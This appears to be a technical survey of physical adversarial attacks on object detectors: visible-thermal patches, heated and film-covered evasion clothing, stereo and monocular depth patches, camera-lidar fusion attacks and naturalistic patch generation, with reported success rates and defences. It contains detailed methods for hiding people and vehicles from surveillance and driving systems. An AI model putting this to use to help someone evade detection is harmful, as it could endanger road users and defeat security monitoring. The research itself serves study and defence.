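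$$d=\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{f(x)-c}$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the image with the patch. The value is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 when confidence has fallen to the threshold. The search ranks shapes by the smaller of their two $d$ values, so a shape gains nothing by fooling the easier detector even more thoroughly. When Wei and colleagues ranked by the sum instead, success fell from 73.33% to 50.83%.

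The tests used 120 pairs of street images in which the detectors had found the person with high confidence, and counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the person. Two patches per person succeeded on 73.33% of the pairs against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN. Plain shapes of the same size in the same places succeeded about 5% of the time on average, so the patches' outline accounts for nearly all of the effect. An extended version of the study, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), also optimised the patches' position, which raised the success rate against YOLOv3 to 83.33%.

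With real aerogel on a person 4 metres away, the success rate was 73.50% from the front, 67.00% at 15 degrees and 46.50% at 30 degrees. It was 57.00% outdoors. These trials did not include a plain shape as a control.

Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, added colour. They first optimised an eight-sided shape against the thermal detector, then filled it with coloured squares optimised against the visible-light detector. The physical version is a poster with cold packs on the back. In edited images, the patch hid 98.17% of targets from a pair of YOLOv3 detectors but only 50.00% from a pair based on the transformer DETR. A single-colour version still reached 90.00% on YOLOv3, so most of the effect there came from the shape.

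In the physical test, the thermal detector missed every target and the visible-light detector missed 87.50%. At one angle, the visible-light detector's miss rate was 81.80%, which matches 9 misses in 11 images, so the test may have been very small.

### From colour to heat

Wei's group, and Hu and Shi, fitted their shapes to one image at a time. *CDUPatch* is a universal patch heated by sunlight. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a printed board in the sun develops warm and cool areas that follow the print. Long and colleagues photographed boards of many colours with both cameras and trained a small network to predict a pixel's thermal brightness from its colour. During optimisation, the software pastes the patch into the colour image and its predicted thermal version into the thermal image, then adjusts the printed colours to lower the detection scores in both.

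The physical patch is a foam board 1.2 metres wide on the roof of a car, filmed from a drone. In edited drone images, the patch succeeded 57.5% to 70.4% of the time against four CNN detectors, compared with 2.4% to 11.2% for random patches. A patch made for one of these detectors still succeeded 45.2% to 57.4% of the time against the others.

These rates are not comparable with those of Wei and colleagues, because they appear to be averages over the two cameras. On the researchers' own dataset, the patch hid vehicles from YOLOv5 69.2% of the time in colour images and 73.8% in thermal images. The rate in the main results is 71.5%, the exact average of the two. The share of vehicles that both detectors missed could be anywhere from 43.0% to 69.2%.

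The thermal part of the attack also needs daylight, though Long and colleagues report that the pattern appears under cloud as well as in sunshine. They also report success rates of 63.0% to 73.2% on LLVIP, a dataset with 24 night scenes and 2 day scenes by Hu and Shi's count. Software can paste a sun-warmed pattern into a night scene, but a real board would cool after sunset, so the patch should fail at night, when a second camera is most useful.

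### Clothing that changes when heated

In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches it on. Battery-powered heating pads under the cloth warm it to about 30 °C, which turns a black dye transparent and reveals a printed pattern. The warm pads also show up in the thermal image, in a shape the researchers optimised to fool a thermal detector. The change takes about 50 seconds and reverses as the cloth cools.

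Evidence that the shirt fools both cameras together is thin. In edited images from one visible dataset, the print hid 38.4% to 54.4% of people from four detectors. In LLVIP's thermal images, the heated shape hid 80.2% to 88.6% of people. The visible and thermal images show different people, so these results don't show how often the same person would be hidden from both cameras. The abstract gives a physical success rate above 80%, which is surprisingly high given the print's results in edited images. The paper doesn't break that rate down by camera or compare it with a control garment. The print stopped working beyond 30 metres, although the thermal pattern still worked.

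Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, object to designs based on temperature, because wind, weather and the state of the target all change it. They instead combine materials with different emissivities, such as coated aluminium and ceramic, and argue that the pattern's relative contrast then stays the same at any temperature. This holds for emitted radiation alone. With reflected radiation included, two materials at the same temperature $T$ differ by

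$$M_1-M_2=(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4-T_{\text{env}}^4)$$

The thermal contrast disappears when the patch is as warm as its surroundings. Huang and colleagues assume that the target is warmer, which is reasonable for a running car in cool weather but not for every scene. They tested the patch in simulation.

### Clothing made of fabric and film

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, ran the most thorough physical test of a visible-thermal attack so far. Xiaopei Zhu also led the work on the bulb board and the aerogel coat. The new attack uses a shirt and trousers made of printed fabric and thin aluminium film, which looks cold against a warm body in thermal images.

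An earlier garment had transparent film on top of the printed fabric, which let the two patterns overlap. But that film let through 30% less light and dulled the print. Aluminium film is cheaper and easier to get, but it covers the print completely. Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues therefore divided the clothing into squares of 25 millimetres and made each one either fabric or film. A fabric square can have any printed colour, but body heat determines how it looks to the thermal camera. A film square looks cold, but its colour is fixed. In symbols, square $i$ has the appearance

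$$X_i=p_i\,(r_i,g_i,b_i,t_{\text{body}})+(1-p_i)\,(r_{\text{film}},g_{\text{film}},b_{\text{film}},t_{\text{film}})$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the colour values, $t$ is the thermal brightness, and $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film.

The printed colours are continuous, so the optimiser can follow the gradient, but $p_i$ must be 0 or 1 because each square either has film or doesn't. A simple workaround is to let $p_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 during the optimisation and round it at the end. However, the colours are then optimised for partly filmed squares, which can't be made.

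The method adjusts both kinds of variable at every step. It picks about 70% of the squares at random, rounds their $p_i$ to 0 or 1 and adjusts only their colours. In the remaining squares, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts only $p_i$, which can still take any value. It picks new squares at each step, so every square's material and colour can change. Most colours therefore adapt to real materials, while the choice of material can still change until the end.

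In edited images, this raised the success rate from 46.4–88.4%, depending on the detector, to 98.8–100%. A standard alternative, which rounds all the squares when computing the detector's score but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, reached 86.8–96.8%.

The researchers built matching colour and thermal 3D models of a clothed person to design clothing that works from every side. They optimised a separate pattern for each type of detector. In the physical test, five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. A phone and a thermal camera filmed them from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres, producing 5,220 image pairs. The confidence threshold was 0.6. The rates below are shares of all the people present, and net attack success uses the random pattern as its control.

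| Detector | Ordinary clothes, physical | Random pattern, physical | Optimised, edited images | Optimised, physical | Net attack success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 57.9 points |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 55.0 points |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 99.8% | 79.2% | 63.9 points |
| YOLOv11, colour only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 98.8% | 61.2% | 52.4 points |
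| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 99.4% | 64.4% | 54.7 points |

The optimised clothes succeeded 99.6% of the time on average in edited images and 71.0% in the physical test. The detectors also missed 9.4% to 19.6% of people in ordinary clothes. Subtracting those misses leaves an average physical success of about 57 percentage points, slightly more than for the aerogel coat, which had to fool only a thermal camera. The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes, so wearing squares of film is not enough to hide someone.

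For the independent pair, the physical results include only a separate rate for each detector. Both detectors missed the wearer at the same time in between 25.6% and 61.2% of cases, so the clothes did worse than the 71.0% average against a system that raises the alarm when either detector finds someone.

### Transfer between types of fusion

Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues then used edited images to test each pattern on detectors it was not made for. Each column is a pattern, named after the detector it was made for. The researchers also made patterns for the detectors in the first four rows, but used those in the last four only for testing. "Pair" means independent colour and thermal detectors.

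| Tested on | Early-fusion pattern | Middle-fusion pattern | Late-fusion pattern | YOLOv11 pattern | Pattern made on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 81.8% | 92.8% | 61.0% | 99.8% |
| Middle fusion | 99.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Late fusion | 11.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 38.2% | 99.4% |
| YOLOv11 pair | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| RPN, early fusion | 95.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
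| AR-CNN, middle fusion | 67.8% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 42.0% | 76.4% |
| RPN, late fusion | 96.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 78.6% | 97.4% |
| Deformable DETR pair | 48.6% | 70.6% | 91.8% | 70.4% | 99.0% |

A pair seems to count as a success only if both detectors fail. The YOLOv11 pattern's rate for pairs is 98.4%, slightly below its separate rates of 98.8% and 99.4%, as expected for a joint count.

Patterns made for a single fused detector almost never hid anyone from the YOLOv11 pair, with success rates of at most 1.0%. The early-fusion pattern hid every person from its own detector, yet in 99% of cases at least one YOLOv11 detector still found the person from one image alone. The images therefore contained enough information, but the fused detector failed to use it, which is evidence against the premise that fusion will use a clean channel. However, the models differ in more than their fusion, so YOLOv11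 may simply be better at finding people.

The Deformable DETR results support this second explanation. Deformable DETR is also an independent pair, but the same three patterns hid people from it 48.6% to 91.8% of the time, so keeping the detectors separate does not by itself protect against them. Late fusion was equally inconsistent. The late-fusion detector used for optimisation resisted most patterns made on other detectors, but the RPN version was easy to fool.

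A pattern optimised on all four targets succeeded at least 96.2% of the time on each. The largest gain in the table, from 1.0% or less to 96.2% on the YOLOv11 pair, came from including that pair in the optimisation, so it isn't transfer. The combined pattern did modestly better on the four detectors used only for testing, averaging 91.9%, compared with 87.8% for the late-fusion pattern alone.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) also challenges the idea that one clean sensor is sufficient. It describes a patch that attacks models combining a camera with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures depth. The patch works through the camera alone, even though these models rely more on the LiDAR.

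### Why older patches do worse in newer tests

The patch of Wei's group has very different success rates in different papers.

| Where it was tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, edited images | 69.17–73.33% |
| Hu and Shi, edited images | 89.73% |
| Long and colleagues (*CDUPatch*), edited images | 33.7–54.5% |
| Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues, edited images | 2.8–27.8% |
| Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues, physical | 21.0–33.4% |

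One reason is that Wei and colleagues searched for a new shape for every image and started from images chosen in advance. Long and colleagues wanted a single patch that works on many vehicles, and point out that a shape fitted to one scene tends to fail in another. Hu and Shi's patch, also fitted to one image at a time, scored 98.17% in their paper but between 21.0% and 41.3% in the *CDUPatch* tests.

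The camera's position probably explains most of the drop in the physical test. Wei and colleagues filmed from within 30 degrees of the front, where their success rates average about 60% if each angle counts equally. Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues filmed from all sides, and this front range is only a sixth of a full circle. If a flat patch worked 60% of the time in that range and did nothing elsewhere, where detectors miss about 14% of people anyway, the overall success rate would be about 22%, compared with the measured average of 27.5%.

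The tests also differed in their detectors, distances and thresholds. Wei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 in their physical test, while Xiaopei Zhu's group used 0.6, and a lower threshold makes hiding harder. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. The older rates may therefore be correct, but they were measured on an easier task than hiding a person who is free to turn around.

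### Moving the target in the thermal image

An attacker can also target the step that combines the two images. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists feature alignment among the weak points that fusion adds. In September 2026, Zhu, Ming and colleagues attacked this step with a method called CamoShift, described in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*.

CamoShift makes a visible patch that resembles rust, dried mud or another surface texture. A network like the one in *CDUPatch* predicts the patch's thermal appearance. The software then moves the whole target a short distance in the thermal image while leaving it in place in the colour image. A small network sets the direction and distance for each target, up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels along each axis depending on the target's size. The optimisation favours shifts that lower the detection score and increase the mismatch between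 the two cameras' features.

The researchers tested vehicles and people from four datasets on three detectors, including C2Former and COMO, which are both designed to correct misalignment. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector found nothing at either the original or the shifted position. All patches came from COMO.

| Detector | Success rate across the four datasets | mAP without attack | mAP with attack |
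|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 64.28–78.44% | 77.02–92.47% | 20.26–27.52% |
| C2Former | 67.08–86.96% | 70.37–91.03% | 15.95–39.91% |
| COMO | 57.32–65.84% | 85.78–92.80% | 21.81–33.45% |

On drone images, YOLOv8 found no vehicle at the original position in 93.7% of cases, but in about 15% of cases it found one at the shifted position. In those cases, a system that only has to detect whether a vehicle is present would still have worked.

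The study also measured each part's contribution on COMO. A patch with no thermal counterpart succeeded 32.3% of the time, which suggests a fused detector often fails even when its thermal image is clean. Adding the thermal counterpart raised the rate to 53.1%, but making the patch look natural lowered it to 44.2%. Moving the target raised it to 60.2%, and a better balance between the goals raised it to 64.2%.

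The increase from 44.2% to 60.2% depends on software that cuts the target out of the thermal image, fills the hole with invented background and pastes the target back in a new place. A patch can't do this, because rust-coloured stickers don't change where a car's heat appears. Yueqi Zhu and colleagues justify the shift by noting that two cameras may take their pictures at slightly different times, so a moving object appears in different places.

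This does happen, and the size is plausible. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 60 centimetres in 43 milliseconds, which is 12 pixels if each pixel covers 5 centimetres of road. But that shift comes from the cameras' timing and the car's speed, so it would follow the direction of travel, and a parked car wouldn't shift at all. CamoShift uses whatever direction works best. *Safety in Embodied AI* classifies an earlier attack that misaligns two sensors in time as digital, and CamoShift's shift belongs in the same category unless the attacker can control the cameras.

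An attacker might imitate a small shift by insulating one side of a vehicle and heating something beside the other, but the paper reports no physical trials. It also has no control in which the software moves the target without adding a patch, so it is unknown how much of the success comes from misalignment alone.

Patches made on YOLOv8 succeeded 90.61% of the time on C2Former, slightly more than on YOLOv8 itself, and 59.26% on COMO. Since the software also moved the target in every test image, these rates don't show how well the patch alone would transfer. The camouflaged patch with its predicted thermal pattern is the only physically possible part of the attack, and the best available figure for it is the 44.2% on COMO, in edited images.

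### Defences

The most common defence was adversarial training, which had a similar effect in three studies, all in edited images.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, aerogel shapes | 73.33% | 50.00% | Smoothing the image: 64.17% |
| Hu and Shi, poster with cold packs | 98.17% | 68.31% | Filling in the patch: 33.72% |
| Yueqi Zhu and colleagues, CamoShift | 78.4% | 52.1% | Denoising the features: 73.3%; purifying the input: 74.5% |

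Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by 23 to 30 percentage points in each case. Smoothing did little against the aerogel because each patch has only one colour and so no fine texture to remove. Filling in the patch worked best, but Hu and Shi supplied the patch's location, which a real system would have to detect.

Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues tested the fabric-and-film clothing against eight defences, including adversarial training, image compression and three recent methods designed to counter attacks on object detectors. The clothing's attack success rate stayed at 70% or more against all eight.

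None of these defences checks whether the two cameras agree. One way to do so, suggested by the transfer results, is to run independent detectors beside the fused one and raise an alarm if any of them finds a person. The YOLOv11 pair would have caught at least 99% of the people the single-detector fusion patterns were designed to hide. But an attacker who knew about the check could optimise a pattern against the pair as well. The combined pattern, which was optimised this way, hid people from both YOLOv11 detectors 96.2% of the time in edited images.

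## Patches against systems that also measure depth

Robots and self-driving cars often combine a colour image with depth, the distance to each visible point. Whether depth helps defend against patches depends on how the system gets it. A printed patch on the back of a car doesn't change the car's shape, so a sensor that measures distance with its own light barely reacts to it. But a patch that fools the colour model can also fool software that infers distance from camera images.

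### Measured and inferred depth

Lidar, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars, sends out infrared pulses and times their return. If a pulse returns after time $t$, the surface it hit is at a distance of

$$r=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A sheet of paper a tenth of a millimetre thick changes $r$ by a tenth of a millimetre, which is far less than the sensor's own error. Ink can change how strongly the pulse comes back, but not how long it takes. To change the measured distances, attackers need laser equipment or specially shaped objects, as *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) points out, whereas a cheap printed patch is enough to attack a camera.

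A stereo system infers depth from two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. If this shift, the disparity, is $d$ pixels, the depth is

$$z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the distance between the cameras. With $f=700$ and $B=0.5$ metres, a disparity of 50 pixels means that the point is 7 metres away. The geometry is exact, but the result is only as good as the match.

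Software can also estimate depth from a single image. A small object nearby and a large one far away can look identical in a photograph, so the software must rely on what it has learned about typical scenes. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) that this reliance makes such software inherently vulnerable. Their printed patches changed the estimated depth of the area they covered.

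### Errors in depth from one image

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Cheng and colleagues attached printed patches to a vehicle and caused average depth errors of more than 6 metres in driving video from real roads. It also describes Pi-Jack, a patch that was made to corrupt depth estimates but also worked against models that detect objects in three dimensions.

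The error can spread beyond the patch. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguised a patch as a manhole cover and disturbed the estimated depth over an area 239% of the patch's size, although its loss function covered only the area under the patch. A random patch had almost no effect, so the pattern caused the error. The road tests were in a simulator.

An attacker can project light onto an object instead of printing a patch. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns onto objects and tested each candidate pattern in the real scene. Parts of the objects disappeared from the estimated depth map.

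Simple filtering is a poor defence. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), a median blur weakened the patches considerably but caused noticeable depth errors in images without a patch.

### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

Stereo matching has a different weakness. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then a point in one image matches several points in the other almost equally well. Writing $C(x,d)$ for the mismatch at pixel $x$ when the software tries disparity $d$,

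$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. In the example above, a pattern that repeats every 25 pixels would match at a disparity of 25 as well as at 50, and the software might place the object at 14 metres instead of 7.

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that repeating a texture in a small patch was not enough to mislead a stereo depth model. RAFT-Stereo, a recent model, placed such a patch at 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. Adding a grid of gaps between the repeats raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. The researchers then optimised the texture and the gaps together to make the model place a nearby patch at an infinite distance.

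Xing and colleagues tested patches of about 0.9 by 1.3 metres in street scenes and counted a pixel as fooled if the model overestimated its distance by more than a set factor. The optimised patch fooled 55.30% of pixels on PSMNet, 92.38% on the transformer STTR and 97.07% on DeepPruner. Patches adapted from two earlier whole-image attacks fooled at most 8.29% on any model, though the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because those attacks were not designed as patches.

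The printed patch also made a board look farther away, but the errors were smaller than in edited images. The researchers took the two views one after the other with a single phone, so imprecise positioning may explain part of the difference. They then tested the patch on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera that uses stereo matching. The published depth maps show clear disturbances, including when the patch was rotated, but the paper gives no failure rate.

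A depth camera that matches two views can make the same mistakes as other stereo systems, so a patch may corrupt both its colour and depth output. The RealSense result matters because buyers might assume that a depth camera measures distance directly.

A flat patch also looks different from different angles. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered an object's whole surface with an optimised texture so that the pattern stayed consistent across the two cameras' viewpoints. One version made the object blend into its surroundings in the depth map.

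### Colour and measured depth in object recognition

A printed patch alters the camera image but leaves an independent depth measurement almost unchanged. Early studies examined whether the depth data was enough to protect a model that combines both.

*Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) studied RCFusion, which classifies household objects from colour and depth (RGB-D). RCFusion processes the two in separate CNNs and merges features from every layer. Its depth input records the direction each surface faces, which a flat sticker on a flat surface would barely change.

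| Model and input | Accuracy, RGB-D Object Dataset | Accuracy, OCID |
|---|---|---|
| RCFusion, colour and depth | 95.04% | 91.51% |
| RCFusion, colour only | 88.70% | 87.02% |
| RCFusion, depth only | 82.03% | 40.35% |
| ResNet-18, colour only | 87.65% | 88.08% |

Depth alone did badly on OCID because many of its objects have similar shapes, such as balls and oranges.

Zheng and colleagues first added faint perturbations to the whole image. A small perturbation of both colour and depth, or of colour alone, reduced accuracy to zero. Changing depth alone required a larger perturbation to have the same effect.

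They then optimised patches that covered up to a quarter of the image and changed only the colour channel, not depth. RCFusion was only slightly more accurate than the colour-only ResNet-18, and its advantage shrank as the patch grew. The patches were digital, and each was fitted to one image.

To explain why colour was weaker, the researchers compared the network's layers using centred kernel alignment:

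$$\text{CKA}(X,Z)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(X,Z)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(X,X)\,\text{HSIC}(Z,Z)}}$$

$X$ and $Z$ are two layers' outputs for the same images, and HSIC measures how strongly they depend on each other. The score is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for independent ones. Layers in the depth network were more alike than those in the colour network. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the depth network had therefore learned a simpler, smoother function, which small changes are less likely to disrupt.

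Another possible explanation is that the model relied less on depth, especially on OCID, where depth alone identified only 40% of objects. Corrupting a channel that contributes little should do less damage. Robot grasping fits this explanation. In *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that grasping models are more sensitive to depth than to colour because they depend on an object's geometry. Their software steers a robot's grip away from human hands by inserting matching colour and depth patches into the camera's frames, though a printed sheet could not reproduce the depth patch.

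Zheng and colleagues' defence rejects images whose features are unusual for the predicted class. It averages the features $R(x)$ of each class's training images to find a centre $C_\gamma$, and rejects a new image if

$$\|R(x)-C_\gamma\|_2>\beta$$

They chose $\beta$ so that the defence would reject 10% of unaltered images. They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and optimised against it. Accuracy fell more slowly with the defence than without it, but still reached zero when the attacker could make large enough changes across the whole image. Adversarial training helped only slightly.

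The defended model's accuracy even rose when the researchers added a small patch. Part of this increase may come from the scoring, which counted a rejection as an error on clean images but as a success on attacked ones. With a 10% rejection rate, this difference alone could raise accuracy by up to about ten percentage points, even if the model behaved the same way. The results appear mostly as curves, so the size of the real benefit is hard to determine.

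In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a similar weakness in a model that combined colour and thermal images to label every pixel of a street scene. They applied a faint perturbation to the whole image. With pixel changes of up to 20 out of 255, the model kept 36.9% of its original overlap score when they attacked the colour image, 40.6% when they attacked the thermal image and 27.6% when they attacked both. They concluded that the model did not fully use the clean sensor's complementary information. The study did not test patches or depth, and its tables include no single-sensor model, so they don't show whether fusion helped.

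### Attacking lidar fusion through the camera

*Fusion is Not Enough* provides stronger evidence, because it tested its camera-only patches on six more advanced camera-lidar models, with white-box access to each.

The basic reason such an attack can work is simple. Suppose a patch changes one image feature by $\Delta$, and the model adds image and lidar features together with learned weights. Each fused feature then becomes

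$$c_i'=c_i+w_i\Delta$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the altered image feature. The lidar features are still correct, but they don't cancel the error, which passes into the rest of the model.

In one experiment, the researchers digitally placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres in front of the car. It lowered mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 on BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 on BEVFusion-MIT, but barely affected the other four fusion models. The study had no unoptimised patch as a control, but a patch lying on the road doesn't cover the pedestrians or cars around it, so the detector can't have missed them because the patch was hiding them.

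BEVFusion-PKU gets most of its useful information from lidar. On the standard benchmark, its mAP is 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both. Adding cameras to lidar raises mAP by 0.03 without an attack, but it also allows a patch on the road to hide many nearby objects.

The researchers attribute the difference between models to the image encoder. Both BEVFusion models use Swin, a transformer, while most of the others use ResNet, a CNN. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on the objects. The explanation is plausible, since attention can spread a patch's influence farther, but the evidence is a sensitivity map for one retrained model.

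Using ResNet did not protect an object that itself carried the patch. A 1-metre-wide patch on the back of a car reduced the car's average detection score across all six models from 0.728 to 0.156, but barely affected the detection of other objects.

The physical test was less complete because the lidar never scanned the printed patch. The researchers photographed three people near a printed road patch and put the photographs into 30 recorded frames, keeping the original lidar data from people standing in similar places. The average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, below the study's threshold of 0.3. A flat sheet should hardly affect the lidar data, but the researchers did not check this assumption.

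Distance also limits the attack. In a separate test with a larger road patch, mAP fell by 59% at 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and less than 1% at 10 metres.

Late fusion would confine the damage to the camera's detections, and the final result would depend on how much weight the system gives each sensor. At the time of the study, publicly available driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo used late fusion. Comparing the two sensors' outputs could reveal an attack, but the paper notes that a system would still have to decide which sensor to rely on.

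### When the attacker can also change the shape

An attacker needs an object with a misleading shape and surface to corrupt both the image and the measured depth. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, placed a digitally designed object on a car's roof and hid the car more than half the time. The object's effect on the colour image contributed more than its effect on the lidar. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, also designed an object to fool both sensors. They confirmed the effect with 3D-printed objects and real devices, according to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024).

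*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates pedestrian figures that detectors miss. A language model edits a written description of the figure's shape and clothing, other software turns the description into a 3D object, and the detectors' confidence scores guide the next edit. The attacker needs no gradients but makes 800 queries for each frame of driving data. The table shows how often the detectors missed the figure in simulated camera and lidar data.

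| Figure optimised against | Colour detector | Camera-lidar detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Colour detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Camera-lidar detector | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both detectors | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

A figure optimised against the colour detector had almost no more effect on the fused detector than the control did (23% compared with 20%). This is consistent with *Fusion is Not Enough*, whose patches changed only the camera image but were optimised against the fused model itself. Fooling a separate colour detector is therefore poor evidence that a patch will fool a fused system, even if that system is vulnerable through its camera channel.

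Figures optimised against both detectors transferred well. Without further changes, they fooled both detectors 53.7% of the time when the researchers replaced the colour detector and 66.2% when they replaced the fusion model. But nobody has built these figures, and their success depends on shape as well as surface, so the results are weak evidence about flat patches.

### Colour, depth and thermal data together

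No published study appears to have tested one patch on colour, depth and thermal data together. Research on combined sensors is limited in general; of the 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception that Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed in *SoK*, only a few examined sensor fusion.

The closest result uses radar as the third sensor. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Yi Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used two small objects to hide a car from a system with a camera, lidar and radar in real-world tests. Each object had a colour patch, smooth metal to deflect radar, and reflective properties to disturb the lidar. Radar doesn't record heat, so the experiment does not show what a thermal camera would have detected.

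Tests on two types of sensor do not show whether an attack would also fool a third. The clothing made by Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues from fabric and film fooled colour and thermal detectors, but a lidar might still measure the shape of the person wearing it. The smooth aluminium film might also reflect some laser pulses away from the sensor and leave holes in the depth data. Only a test with all three sensors could show which effect matters more.

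Success rates against pairs of sensors also don't determine the success rate against all three. Suppose a patch defeats colour and depth together in 60 of 100 scenes, colour and thermal together in 60, and depth and thermal together in 60. It could defeat all three in as few as 40 scenes or as many as 60. This range assumes three detectors that work independently. A fused model trained on all three inputs might rely on each one differently from a model trained on two, so its weak input could also be different.

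A third sensor could also help, because two sensors can outvote one that a patch has fooled. With only two, there is no majority to show which is wrong when they disagree. Voting helps much less if the system estimates depth from the colour images, because one printed patch could then corrupt two of the three votes.

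## Patches designed to look natural

A patch that fools a camera can still fail if a guard or a passer-by finds it suspicious. Researchers have therefore made patches that resemble dogs, cats, stains and product labels. These naturalistic patches are usually weaker than unrestricted ones, and the meaning of "natural" varies between studies.

### What counts as natural

A patch may look natural because people don't notice it, because they notice it but find it ordinary, or because an image model gives it a high score for resembling the pictures the model learned from. People would notice a bright cartoon on a shirt, but few would be suspicious because cartoon shirts are common. A model would give the cartoon a low score if the comparison pictures were photographs and a high one if they were T-shirt designs.

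Most of the methods below try to make the patch look ordinary by keeping it close to pictures that the attacker or a model treats as typical.

### Copying a style

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, attacked image classifiers with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another. Their method, AdvCam, can disguise an adversarial pattern as stains on a stop sign or as a product label. The attacker chooses a region of the object and a reference picture for the style. The optimiser then changes only the pixels in that region to minimise

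$$L=L_{\text{style}}+L_{\text{content}}+L_{\text{smooth}}+\lambda L_{\text{attack}}$$

The content loss keeps the object recognisable by comparing a CNN's deeper features before and after the change. The style loss compares the altered image $x'$ with the reference picture $s$:

$$L_{\text{style}}=\sum_l \left\|G(F_l(s))-G(F_l(x'))\right\|^2$$

$F_l$ stands for the features in layer $l$ of the CNN, and $G$ is their Gram matrix. Each entry in the matrix is the product of two features, summed over all positions in the image. The matrix records which colours and textures occur together but not where they occur, so the optimiser can rearrange the stains as long as they still look like stains.

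Duan and colleagues started with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and raised it in steps until the attack succeeded, so they gave up no more of the disguise than necessary. For printed versions, they optimised for the worst of several random views instead of the average. They made the patterns on one copy of VGG-19 and tested them on another that they had trained separately, which measures transfer to new weights but not to a new architecture.

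### Searching a generator

AdvCam needs a reference picture for each disguise. Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN) that had already learned to produce realistic pictures. Its generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image. The attacker keeps the generator fixed and searches for a $z$ whose picture fools the detector:

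$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(A(G(z),x,t))\big]+\beta L_{\text{smooth}}(G(z)),\qquad \|z\|\le\tau$$

The limit $\tau$ controls how natural the patch looks. The generator was trained mostly on vectors near zero, so vectors far from zero tend to produce strange pictures. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of $\tau$ on YOLOv3-tiny, a small CNN detector. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 100 lowered mAP from 23.43% to 13.21%, but the patches looked unrealistic.

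Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, adapted the search for an attacker with black-box access. A GAN makes this easier because the attacker has to adjust only 120 latent numbers, compared with 49,152 colour values in a patch of 128 by 128 pixels. In each round, the software adds $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$ to the current $z$, generates a patch from each and measures the loss $L_i$ from the detector's confidence scores. It then estimates the gradient as

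$$g\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,\epsilon_i$$

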